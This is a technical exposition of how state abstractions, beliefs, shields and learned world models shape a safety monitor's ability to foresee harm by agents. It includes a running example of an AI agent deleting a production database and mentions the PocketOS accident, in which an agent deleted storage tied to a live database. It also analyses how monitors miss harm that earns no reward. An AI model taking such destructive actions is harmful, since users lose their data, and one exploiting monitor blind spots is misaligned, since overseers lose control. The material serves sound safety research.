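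Bisimulation is the strictest of five types of abstraction Li, Walsh and Littman compared in 2006. Their shorter paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), summarizes the results. In the table, the value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, usually with later rewards counting for less.

| Type | States may share a cell if they agree on | Does planning with the cells give a best policy? | Does Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, give one? |
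|---|---|---|---|
| Model (bisimulation) | Each action's reward and its chances of leading to each cell | Yes | Yes |
| Qπ | The value of each action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Q* | The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| a* | The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the values may never settle |
| π* | The best action | Not always | Not always |

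According to Abel, each type is a special case of the one below it, so the permitted cells become coarser down the table. The last type fails because states with the same best action can differ in value, and an agent needs to know a state's value to decide whether to head for it. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) recounts a three-state example by Andrew McCallum in which merging states by their best action makes it impossible to recover the optimal policy.

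The a* type can be risky for a different reason. Walsh and colleagues test three of the types on a grid world whose state consists of two coordinates, a colour, and a counter. The colour affects only the penalty for an action that does not help the agent reach its goal. The Q* abstraction keeps the colour, but the a* abstraction drops it. The a* abstraction is therefore adequate for an agent that always acts optimally, but monitors exist largely because agents make mistakes, and this abstraction can merge a state in which a mistake does little harm with one in which the same mistake is disastrous.

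Risk depends on what the agent will do, which may be far from optimal. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a given policy performs, often from data gathered under another policy. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) reports that researchers have studied abstraction extensively for learning policies but hardly at all for evaluating them, and it sets out separate conditions for evaluation. The condition of equal risk within each cell also concerns evaluation. It permits some cells that the table forbids, and vice versa.

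### Harm that carries no reward

All five types preserve something about reward, so they preserve risk only to the extent that the reward reflects harm. Suppose the agent earns 1 for running the delete command without an error message, and the run then ends. The command earns 1 on either server. Neither "test data gone" nor "customers' data gone" brings any further reward, so these two outcomes are bisimilar. The two servers are then bisimilar too, provided the agent's other actions also earn the same on both. Even the strictest abstraction in the table may therefore put the two servers, whose risks are 0% and 90%, in one cell without any loss of reward to the agent.

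Adding a penalty for harm does not always solve the problem. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 for losing customers' data, but the reward for a job on a production server is 1.9 instead of 1. The expected reward on the production server is then 1.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 1, the same as on the test server, so the two can share a cell again. To rule this out, a designer has to keep harm separate from other rewards. The designer can forbid cells that mix bad states with others, or use a second reward signal that records only harm, like the one Fatemi and colleagues used to find dead-ends.

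Some learning methods merge states in this way by design. McCallum's *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* describes an agent that splits an internal state only when doing so helps it predict reward, so it creates "only as much memory as needed to perform the task at hand".

His later algorithm, U-Tree, starts with a single state and tries splitting it by present or past observations, keeping a split if a statistical test finds that future rewards differ between the two sides. McCallum (1996), in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a simulated driver weaving through highway traffic. The driver lost 10 points for scraping a slower truck and 1 point whenever a faster truck behind was sounding its horn, and otherwise gained 0.1 for making progress. The task had more than 21,000 world states and 2,500 possible sensor readings. U-Tree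 reduced these to 143 internal states and drove better than a policy an expert had spent two hours writing.

Scraping a truck carried a heavy penalty, so distinctions that predicted a scrape were useful to the algorithm. If the simulation had also included cyclists whom the driver could endanger without penalty, detecting a cyclist would have been no more useful to the algorithm than detecting the colour of a truck.

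Under McCallum's formal definition, which has the same gap, an agent has a "hidden state problem" if its state lacks the Markov property with respect to actions and utility. An agent at the delete screen has no such problem if it earns the same reward on both servers, whatever happens to the customers. Neural networks that learn their states from reward can also fail to distinguish situations that earn the same reward but differ in harm.

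### Bounds for approximate grouping

States rarely match exactly, so engineers usually group similar ones into cells. If the risks of the states in a cell differ by at most ε, the cell's average risk is within ε of each state's risk. Suppose the average is 0.25, ε is 0.03 and the monitor's threshold is 0.3. No state in the cell can have a risk above 0.28, so the monitor correctly raises no alarm for any of them.

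An engineer who doesn't know the risks may have to calculate them step by step from a coarse chain, and the errors can add up. Let δ be the largest difference between any two states in the same cell in their probability of moving into any given set of cells. If δ is zero, the chain is lumpable. Each step can add at most δ to the error, so the error in the risk over k steps is at most k × δ. For this bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.03 over ten steps, δ must be at most 0.003. For the one-state description of the stove, δ is 0.8 and the bound is useless. The actual error with one minute left is 0.8 − 0.107 = 0.693.

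Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove similar bounds for reward. They let a reward t steps away count for γᵗ times its face value, where γ is a discount factor below 1, and they scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that an agent merges states only if the optimal value of every action differs by at most ε. The values in the coarse model are then within ε / (1 − γ) of the true ones. An agent that follows the best policy for the coarse model loses at most

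2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best possible policy.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2, out of a maximum possible value of 10. Raising γ to 0.99 gives the distant future more weight and raises the bound to 200. That bound is uninformative because the maximum possible value is then only 100.

Merging states with similar rewards and transitions, an approximate form of bisimulation, has an even weaker guarantee, because the bound also grows with the number of states. With 1,001 states and γ = 0.9, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0000055. These bounds are worst cases, and the actual loss may be much smaller. But they limit only lost reward, so a grouping can satisfy them perfectly and still hide a harm that doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

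### Finer descriptions and limited data

Vereecken and colleagues call one description finer than another if the second merges any two states that the first merges. For example, "screen and server" is finer than "screen". In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that if a coarse signal can be produced from a fine one by discarding detail or adding noise, the best decisions based on the fine signal are at least as good, on average, as the best decisions based on the coarse one. This holds for any set of losses and any initial probabilities, because a monitor with the fine signal can always convert it to the coarse one and make the same decisions as a monitor with only the coarse signal.

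Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another for every set of costs and probabilities, the second can be produced from the first by discarding detail or adding noise. When neither signal can be produced from the other, which one is better depends on the costs and probabilities. For example, some operators might do better with a monitor that detects which server the agent is on, and others with one that detects whether a backup exists.

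Suppose that each alarm in the delete example counts as a loss of 2 units and always prevents the deletion, and that each deleted database counts as a loss of 10. An alarm is worthwhile when 10 × risk is more than 2, which gives the 20% threshold. A monitor that sees only the screen does best by never raising an alarm, for a total loss of 90 × 10 = 900 over 1,000 runs. A monitor that also sees the server raises 100 alarms, for a total loss of 200. If it could also identify the ten production runs that would end harmlessly, the total would fall to 180, so most of the benefit comes from seeing the server.

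Blackwell's result assumes a monitor that knows the correct risk for every cell. A real monitor has to estimate these risks, and finer cells contain fewer examples. Suppose an engineer has records of 100 absences from the stove. About 33 of them last until five minutes are left, when the true risk is 0.328. There is about a three in ten chance that the share of these 33 ending in a violation will fall below the 0.3 threshold. The alarm will then usually come late, though it will come early if the estimate for an earlier minute is too high. If the engineer also divides these absences by the day of the week and by which of four burners was lit, there will be little more than one absence per cell. Most of the estimates will be 0 or 1, and some cells will look dangerous by chance.

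Knowing how the world works can make up for a lack of data. If the engineer knows that the chance of returning is the same in every minute, they can estimate it from all 446 or so minutes in the records and use it to calculate the risk at each clock reading. This reduces the standard error of the estimated risk with five minutes left from about 0.08 to about 0.04.

Large differences in risk take little data to detect. In 20 runs of the delete example, we would expect only two on a production server, but the chance that both would end harmlessly is 1%. Splitting a cell is therefore most worthwhile when its members differ greatly in risk, and least worthwhile when they differ little and examples are scarce. Abel describes work by Jiang and colleagues on an algorithm that chooses between two abstractions by weighing grouping error against estimation error.

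A coarse description can also increase the data needed to identify precursors, particularly those that occur long before the harm. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) describes a factory that tests its products only at the end of the line, where engineers want to find which earlier stage caused a fault. They may record each item's quality at each stage as a grade, although items with the same grade can differ in their material or in the wear on the tools that made them. Items that start a stage with different grades can leave it with similar ones, so later grades provide less evidence about earlier ones. Emadi shows that this can happen even if the detailed process is deterministic.

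In his model, the evidence shrinks by a constant factor η at each stage, so the number of tests needed to detect a stage's effect grows exponentially with its distance from the final test. For a semiconductor line with 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers, he calculates that if η is 0.85, the final results can show the effect of a stage up to about 47 stages back, so the engineers need at least one inspection partway along the line to judge the earliest stages. If η is 0.90, the limit is 72 stages back, so the final test covers the whole line.

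## Histories and belief states

An agent can often separate situations that look alike by remembering how it reached them. In the row of four squares from Kaelbling and colleagues, only the third square, the goal, looks different from the rest. An agent starts in one of the other three, each equally likely. It can move east or west, and each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. An agent without memory that always heads east soon reaches the goal from square 1 or 2, but from square 4 it mostly pushes against the wall. Choosing a direction at random works better because the agent eventually reaches the goal from any square.

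Memory works better still. This is where the agent probably is if it has not yet seen the goal:

| Moves so far | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| East | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| East, then east again | 10% | 16% | 74% |

After two moves the agent should turn around and head west, even though the square in front of it looks the same as it did at the start.

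### Updating a belief

Each row of the table is a belief, and Bayes' rule turns one row into the next. If b is the old belief, a the action and o the new observation, the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s) / Pr(o | a, b), summed over the states s

The sum gives the probability that the action leads to state s′. The factor O(s′, a, o) gives more weight to states that are likely to produce the observation, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

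In the delete example, suppose that some servers show a banner, a short message, at login. It appears in 80% of production runs and 10% of test runs. Logging in does not move the agent to another server, so only the weighting matters. Before login, the probability of being on a production server is 0.1. If the banner appears, it becomes

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 = 0.47

and the risk rises from 9% to 0.47 × 90%, or 42%. If no banner appears, the risk falls to 2%. Counting the 1,000 runs gives the same answer:

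| At login | Test runs | Production runs | Runs that end in harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | 90 | 80 | 72 | 42% |
| No banner | 810 | 20 | 18 | 2% |

A monitor with a 20% threshold now raises 170 alarms and prevents 72 of the 90 deletions. If each alarm counts as 2 units of loss and each deleted database as 10, as before, the total loss is 170 × 2 + 18 × 10 = 520. It was 900 with the screen alone and 200 with the server known.

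After the banner, the agent is still more likely to be on a test server (53%) than on a production server (47%). A monitor that kept only the most probable state would therefore put the risk at zero. Kaelbling and colleagues reject using the most probable state as a summary because an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account, for instance by stopping to read a map when it is lost.

### Why a belief can stand in for the history

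The update needs only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. By the Markov property, the history matters only as evidence about the present world state. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give the same forecast for any future course of action, so a monitor can store a few probabilities instead of the full log. Kaelbling and colleagues call a properly computed belief a "sufficient statistic" for the history, and beliefs themselves have the Markov property.

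All this assumes that T, O and the starting belief are right. Even then, a belief can contain less information than the world state. Zhang and colleagues note that the true state may predict future observations better than the entire history, in which case the belief is only as good as the history. After the banner, 42% is the best estimate from the log, but someone who knew which server it was would put the risk at 0% or 90%.

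Zhang and colleagues study a coarser summary, the causal state, which merges two histories if they give the same probabilities for all future observations and actions. This is the coarsest grouping that keeps all the information about those futures, but it can lose information about risk. Suppose that after login the screen is the same on both servers and the agent behaves the same on both. A history with the banner and one without it then give the same probabilities for what follows, so they share a causal state, although their risks are 42% and 2%. The belief distinguishes them because its model includes the server. Causal states would distinguish them too if a designer counted the loss of customers' data as an observation, even if the agent never sees it.

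### The risk of a belief

Suppose the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the world state. The risk of a belief is then the average risk of the world states, weighted by their probabilities:

riskₖ(b) = Σ b(s) × riskₖ(s)

The formula looks like the one for a cell, but the weights come from the history of this particular run instead of from how often runs visit each state. Junges and colleagues prove the formula for systems whose transition probabilities are all known. It again holds because of the Markov property, which also covers the agent's moves if its policy depends only on the world state.

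If the agent's actions depend on its memory, the formula holds only when the world state includes that memory. For an agent that refuses to delete anything after seeing a banner, the risk after a banner is zero, not 42%. An outside monitor then also needs a belief about the agent's memory, since the agent may have seen things the monitor has not.

### Two doors

Ignorance can itself be a precursor. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors, and danger lies behind the left or the right with equal probability. Anyone who knew which could take the other door at no risk, so neither world state is a point of no return. But the agent does not know. If it takes the left door with probability q, its risk is

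½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

No value of q brings the risk below 50%. A software agent would be in the same position if it had to free disk space by wiping one of two volumes with the same label, and one of them was live.

Someone who checked each world state separately would miss the problem. In each state the lowest achievable risk is zero, and the average of two zeros is zero. That calculation lets the agent use a different policy in each state, which it cannot do if it cannot tell the states apart. In general,

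min over π of Σ b(s) × risk(s, π) ≥ Σ b(s) × min over π of risk(s, π)

where π ranges over the policies available to the agent, and risk(s, π) is the risk from s under π. The gap between the two sides is the part of the risk that comes from ignorance. Here it is the full 50 percentage points.

If the agent believes that the danger is on the left with probability b, the lowest risk it can achieve is the smaller of b and 1 − b, which is greatest at b = ½. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a similar pattern for reward. An agent near the middle of the range of beliefs cannot choose its actions well and tends to earn less, so giving up some reward to get information may be worthwhile. At b = ½, if the agent could first listen at the doors and locate the danger correctly 85% of the time, its risk would fall from 50% to 15%.

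Now suppose that the corridor leading to the doors has a window through which the agent could see the danger. Until it passes the window, the agent can still reduce its risk to zero by looking. Once it has passed without looking, the lowest risk it can achieve is 50%, even though the danger has not moved. A definition of precursors based only on the danger's location would not identify this moment.

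### Choices that nobody can predict

In practice, some transition probabilities may be unknown. In the airport example from Junges and colleagues, nobody knows how likely a maintenance vehicle's driver is to cross the runway. Each way the driver might behave leads to a different belief, so the monitor has to keep a set of beliefs to find the highest risk.

Suppose a noisy sensor reports the vehicle on the right of the runway, then in the middle, then on the left. Under one assumed pattern of driving, the vehicle has a 4/13 probability of still being on the right after the second reading and a 9/13 probability of being in the middle. After the third reading, the most dangerous state, with the vehicle in the middle and the aircraft about to land, has a probability of only about 0.0001. Under another pattern, there is also a 2.9% chance that the vehicle is in the middle while the aircraft is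 further away. A monitor that ignored probabilities could establish only that the most dangerous state was possible, so it would have to report that state's risk in full.

The set of beliefs can become too large to store. Because risk is a weighted average, its highest value always occurs at a corner of the set, so the monitor can ignore the interior. But Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states whose sets have 2ⁿ corners, which is over a million corners for 41 states. The monitor also can't safely drop the corners that look harmless, because a later reading may turn any of them into the worst case.

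Their alternative avoids storing beliefs:

1. Split each state that can produce several readings into copies that each produce only one.
2. Make a copy of the whole model for each reading received so far, and let every transition lead from one copy to the next. From each state in the last copy, add a jump to "harm" with a probability equal to that state's risk, and otherwise to "no harm".
3. Wherever a state's reading differs from the one the monitor received, send the run back to the start.
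4. Find the choices by the driver that maximize the probability of reaching "harm".

Step 3 has the same effect as simulating many runs and discarding those that do not match the sensor readings. The maximum in step 4 is therefore the highest risk consistent with the readings. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of readings.

Junges and colleagues tested both methods on 50 simulated runs of each of eight models, with a limit of one second per reading. On an airport model with 20,232 states and a more complicated sensor, the set of beliefs became unmanageable before the hundredth reading in every run, while the alternative reached the five-hundredth reading in all 50. Storing beliefs did better on a model of two robots, where it completed all 50 runs and the alternative completed 45. The total number of states was a poor guide to difficulty,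 and the number that remained possible after a typical series of readings mattered more.

### Shields and the set of possible states

Unlike a monitor, which raises an alarm, a shield removes dangerous actions from the agent's options. Carr and colleagues build shields that need no probabilities because they track only the support of the belief, which is the set of world states that are still possible. After each action and observation, the shield computes which states the action could lead to from those in the set, then removes any that could not have produced the observation.

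They call a belief "winning" if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and the bad states with probability 0. Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, because an average of risks is zero only if every state with positive weight, however small, has zero risk. The shield allows an action only if every support that could result is winning. The two-door belief is not winning, but it is not a point of no return either, since the agent has an even chance of escaping.

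The slippery grid from Sheng and colleagues shows how strict the shield is. After one move east from column 1, the robot is in column 2 with probability 0.8 and column 3 with probability 0.2, before we take its noisy sensor into account. Another move east hits the obstacle in column 5 only if the robot is in column 3 and slides, so the risk on that move is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. A monitor with a 20% threshold would allow that move, but the shield blocks it because the robot could reach column 5. If the robot moved east twice more instead of once, the risk would be 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.84, or about 42%.

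Sheng and colleagues added shields to a planner that chooses each action by simulating possible futures. The robot entered unsafe states in all nine of their test models without a shield, on average 192 times per run in the worst one, but never with a shield. Calculating one shield for the whole model took more than an hour in the three hardest cases, so they also divided the models into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and calculated a shield for each part. This worked on a model with 1.2 million states.

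Carr and colleagues found that agents that were told which states were possible, but had no shield, still made unsafe choices while learning. This information does not include what will happen next, so an agent without a shield has to learn that by trying actions.

### Intervals for an imperfect camera

Shields that ignore probabilities treat a state with a probability of 0.49 the same as one with a probability of 0.0001, and they can block everything as a result. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, give the example of TaxiNet, a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway. The camera's software makes so many errors that no set of possible states is winning, and a shield like Carr's stops almost every run at the start.

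Scarbro and Mangal reintroduce probabilities but allow for error in them. They assume the designer knows how the aircraft moves and has a set of images labelled with its true position. For each true state, they count how often the software reports each position and calculate a confidence interval for that rate. These intervals give a range of beliefs, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability, β, under every belief in the range.

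In their worked example there are two states, and the belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The software then gives a report that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest new belief in state 1 combines the lowest old belief with the least favourable rates:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

The highest is 0.871. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it when β is 0.5 and blocks it when β is 0.6.

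The exact range of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to calculate, so the shield uses a simpler range that contains it. The shield can therefore block safe actions, but it cannot allow any that the exact range would rule out. The guarantee weakens quickly over time. At a chosen level of confidence in the intervals, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least (β × γ)ᴴ, where γ is the probability that an action suited to the true state keeps the system safe for one step. In the experiments γ was 1, so with β at 0.95 the guarantee over 20 steps is 36%. Raising it to 95% would require a β of about 0.997.

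Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields over 200 simulated runs per setting. A run fails if the system enters an unsafe state, and is stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table shows each shield at the setting where it had the fewest failures, with the camera's error rates drawn at random from the intervals. "Obstacle" simulates a robot on a grid, with 50 states and only three possible observations.

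| What the shield uses | TaxiNet: fail / stuck | Obstacle: fail / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| The latest observation | 8.5% / 91.5% | 1–2% / 98–99% |
| One belief | 35.5% / 15.5% | 16% / 52% |
| A range of beliefs | 25.5% / 21.5% | 6% / 80% |
| The set of possible states | Blocks almost every run | 1–2% / 98–99% |

Using a range of beliefs instead of a single belief reduced failures on both TaxiNet and the obstacle grid. The share of runs that finished safely rose slightly on TaxiNet, from 49% to 53%, but fell on the obstacle grid, from 32% to 14%. Whether the obstacle grid result is an improvement depends on what happens to a stuck agent, since an aircraft can usually wait for help on a taxiway but not in the air.

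The method was impractical on the two larger models, which had 82 and 344 states. It was also unnecessary on the smaller one, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, because a single observation nearly identified the state. With each shield that the researchers could run there, 97–99% of runs finished safely at the shield's best setting.

### Predicting a fault from a sequence of events

Control engineers have a precise condition for when an observer can always predict a fault before it happens. They use discrete-event systems, models that move from state to state through events, only some of which the observer can see. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) defines a boundary state as one from which a fault may be the next event, and an indicator state as one from which a fault is certain within a finite number of steps. That certainty assumes that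 nobody intervenes.

Genc and Lafortune (2009), in *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems*, study when an observer can predict a fault. Their definition requires that, before any fault occurs, the observer reaches a point where every run that fits the observations so far leads to a fault within some fixed number of steps. The observer can therefore predict every fault without raising false alarms.

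Cassez and Grastien (2013), in *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems*, prove that predictability is equivalent to a simpler condition. Let F be the set of observed sequences that can come from a run in which the fault may happen next, and let N be the set that can come from a run that could continue forever without a fault. The fault is predictable exactly when F and N have no sequence in common. If they shared one, an observer who saw it would have to both raise an alarm and stay silent.

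In their example, a system can either start with a hidden event d, followed by a and then by b forever, or start with a, followed by c and then by the fault. After seeing a, the observer cannot tell which is happening. After a and c, the fault is certain to come next, so it is predictable. If c were also hidden, the fault would be unpredictable, because the observer would have seen only a before it, and a also fits the harmless run.

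Cassez and Grastien check the condition by running two copies of the model on the same observations. The fault is unpredictable if some sequence of observations allows one copy to reach a state in which the fault can happen next while the other stays within states from which the system can avoid the fault forever. The running time grows with the square of the model's size.

The same test shows how early a warning can come. In the example, the warning comes only when the fault is the next event. But if the observer has a clock and knows how long each event can take, it can identify the faulty run when b has not occurred after two time units, at least three time units before the fault. *Interval Predictability in Discrete Event Systems* (2015) also limits how long after the warning the fault may occur, since a warning of a fault at some unknown time may be of little use. *Predictability of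 Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems* extends the idea from single events to patterns. A pattern might be reading a password file and later opening an outside connection, where neither action is harmful alone.

By this standard, the loss of the database is unpredictable even with the banner. The banner sometimes appears on test servers, so the same log can precede either the loss or a harmless run. The loss would still be unpredictable if the banner appeared in 99.9% of production runs and 0.1% of test runs, although the monitor's estimate would then be excellent. The condition is most useful to engineers who can still add sensors, because it shows which sequences an extra sensor needs to distinguish. Here, the observer would need to know both the server's name and the permission setting that blocks the command in ten of the production runs.

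### When the model is wrong

The accuracy of a belief depends on the model used to compute it. Suppose that developers set the starting belief from a trial in which 1% of runs were on production servers, but in actual use 10% are. After a banner appears, the monitor calculates the probability of a production server as 0.008 / 0.107, or 7.5%, and the risk as 7%. The true risk is 42%, but a monitor with a 20% threshold raises no alarm. Further evidence can correct this kind of error. A second clue, independent of the banner and equally strong, would raise the estimated risk to 35%.

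No evidence can correct a starting probability of zero, because every update multiplies it. Monitors can create such zeros by rounding down small probabilities to save memory. Junges and colleagues give an example in which setting a probability of ¼ to zero makes the next reading impossible by the monitor's own calculation. They conclude that the estimated risk can then be arbitrarily far from the true risk. Planners that represent a belief by a random sample of states can similarly leave out unlikely states, as Sheng and colleagues warn. They drew 10,000 samples at the start of each run. If the samples are independent, a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is missing from a set of that size about 37% of the time.

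An outdated observation model can be worse, because more evidence may increase the error. Suppose a redesign removes the banner from every production server but leaves it on a tenth of the test servers. The monitor still raises an alarm in 90 test runs, but it now misses all 90 harmful runs, assigning each a risk of 2%.

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of change. If an agent starts to visit some states more often, the error rates for each state stay the same, so their intervals remain valid. If the error rates themselves change, the guarantee holds only while the new rates lie within the intervals. If 800 of 1,000 labelled production logins showed the banner, a 95% interval would run from about 77% to 82%. That interval accounts for chance in the sample but not for the redesign, which has reduced the true rate to zero.

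A model may also lack a variable. Suppose each server is set up either to show the banner at every login or never to show it, and the agent logs in twice and sees it both times. If the monitor's model includes the type of server but not this setting, the monitor treats the two banners as independent clues and calculates a risk of 79%. But the second banner adds no information, so the risk is still 42%.

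Leaving out a variable can also hide a danger completely. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield built to avoid bad states remains valid if its model includes transitions that never happen, as long as it omits none that do. In the PocketOS accident, the live database was tied to the storage that the agent deleted. A model without that connection would assign zero risk to the deletion in every state with nonzero probability, and a shield built on it would allow the command. Nothing in the belief would look uncertain, because its probabilities always add up to 1 over the states in the model. This is true whether a designer listed those states or a neural network learned a representation that left the connection out.

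## Latent states learned by neural networks

When a robot learns its own state from camera images, there is no list of what is uncertain, as there would be if an engineer were tracking a belief over variables that someone had chosen. A quantity such as temperature may be missing from the learned state altogether. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) call such gaps "unknown unknowns" in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*

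### Encoder, latent dynamics and classifier

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next. A safety system built on one has three parts:

- The encoder, E, turns an observation o into a latent, z = E(o), which may contain anything from two numbers to several hundred.
- The latent dynamics, f, predict the next latent from the present one and an action.
- The safety classifier, ℓ, gives each latent a score, which is negative if the latent looks unsafe.

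To check an action, the system encodes the latest image, uses f to predict the next several latents, and scores each one. If a score is too low, a safety filter replaces the action with a backup manoeuvre. Engineers like this method because it can learn from labelled images what "spilled" or "burnt" looks like, which is hard to write as a formula.

The encoder is a description, and each of its cells is a set of world states that produce the same latent z. Papers on robot safety call such a set a fibre. The classifier receives only z, so it must give every state in a fibre the same score.

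### Predicting well without the dangerous variable

World models often learn by predicting their own next latent, and an encoder can make that task easier by leaving out information. In the extreme case, it gives every image the same latent, which is perfectly predictable. Designers prevent this by adding a term to the training objective that forces the latents to spread out.

In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove that an encoder can achieve the best possible score on both terms while discarding every unstable part of the state, meaning every part in which a small deviation grows unless the robot corrects it.

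For example, suppose each step halves x₁, adds the robot's push to it, and doubles x₂. If an encoder keeps only x₁, rescaled to have the required spread, the next latent can be predicted perfectly. But an x₂ of 0.01 grows to 0.01 × 2¹⁰ = 10.24 in ten steps. If x₂ were the tilt of a pole that the robot was balancing, the pole would fall while the prediction error stayed at zero.

To remedy this, Toso and colleagues train another network to reconstruct the robot's actions from the latents at the start and end of a short sequence. They prove for linear systems that, if the actions are varied enough and the reconstruction is exact, the encoder must keep every part of the state that the actions can affect within the sequence. On two linear examples, including a simplified cart with a pole, controllers stabilized the system using the new latent but not the old one. The proof does not guarantee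 that the encoder keeps information about a hazard that the robot's actions cannot affect.

### Hot wax and hidden rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy distinguish two ways a latent can fail to support a warning. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the robot is breaking a safety rule now. In a prediction gap, they show that a violation has happened but not that one is coming.

One experiment created an estimation gap by having a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, under a rule that the wax must not exceed 72°C. One world model was trained on colour images and another on colour and thermal images, using 180 recorded lifts of the pan. The robot's ordinary policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the safety filter had to lift it. The filter with the thermal camera did so in all 20 trials, and the colour-only filter in 3 of 20.

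To test the prediction gap, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. More than five spilled grains counted as a spill. The colour camera could see spilled rice but not what was inside the bottle, while a touch sensor on the gripper gave some indication of the contents. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one, while the model that also used touch did so only once.

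Kim and colleagues also looked for a way to detect estimation gaps before using the robot. They measure the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures uncertainty about the label before the observation is seen, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the difference between them by H(Y) gives the share of uncertainty that the observation removes. This share is estimated with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the encoded observation, using learned weights.

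| | Wax: colour | Wax: thermal | Rice: colour | Rice: touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.962 | 0.221 |
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 96.9% | 99.4% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.6% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 68.7% |

The colour camera's 87% accuracy at detecting hot wax is misleadingly close to the thermal camera's. If only 10% of moments are unsafe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time but provides no information. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases, would be 50% for that classifier, and would also show the gap between the two cameras.

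The colour camera's 0.962 for the rice looks reassuring because it concerns spills that have already happened. To compare how well the models predict, the researchers gave each one three steps of history and had it predict the next 16. The colour-only model classified 98.2% of outcomes correctly, and the model with touch classified 98.5% correctly. The difference was clear only in the cases where the two models disagreed, and the model with touch was right in about 75% of those.

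The same test helps explain the wax failures. The colour-only model wrongly predicted a violation in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with thermal images. In one example, the colour-only model predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax. A filter built on such predictions may intervene in time but choose an action that does not help.

A simulation with the same structure produced a stranger failure. A vehicle could overheat on a hot patch of ground, but the colour images showed the damage only after the vehicle left the patch. The colour-only filter learned to stop the vehicle there, so the images never showed the damage even though the vehicle kept getting hotter.

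### What extra sensors in training can repair

Kim and colleagues then trained a third wax model to reconstruct both colour and thermal images from colour images alone. Using this model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera. The model's predictions of an action's effects were also much better, close to those of the model with both cameras.

But the new encoder's images still removed only 15% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, so the filter had little basis for deciding when to act. It intervened at an average wax brightness of 0.522 in the thermal image (standard deviation 0.208), while the filter with both cameras intervened at 0.695 (standard deviation 0.073), closer to the limit of 0.75. Training with thermal images had improved the choice of action, but the robot often lifted the pan well before it needed to.

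### Calibrating the alarm

For the rice, they left the world model alone and changed the alarm threshold using conformal calibration. They collected 50 spills and noted the spill probability the model had predicted for each. They wanted to miss at most 12% of spills, so they set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 predictions. If a new spill arises under the same conditions, its prediction is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 6/51, or 11.8%.

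This argument does not require the model to be accurate. It requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. A poor model can therefore have the same guarantee as a good one, but it pays for it in false alarms:

| | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the predicted chance of a spill | 2% | 24% |
| Full bottle: robot spilled the rice | 7 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
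| Empty bottle: filter stopped the robot needlessly | 41 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The colour-only model gave many real spills a very low probability, so the filter needed a threshold of 2% to catch them. At that threshold, it also stopped most of the harmless attempts to pour from an empty bottle.

### A safe reading for an unsafe state

Calibration can buy safety at the price of false alarms only if dangerous cases sometimes look different from the safest ones. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which they never do. Its state has two coordinates, and u is the control input:

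dx₁/dt = u + c × x₂

dx₂/dt = b × x₁ − a × x₂

The encoder keeps only x₁. The true safety of a state is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5 × x₂, and the system is unsafe when h is negative.

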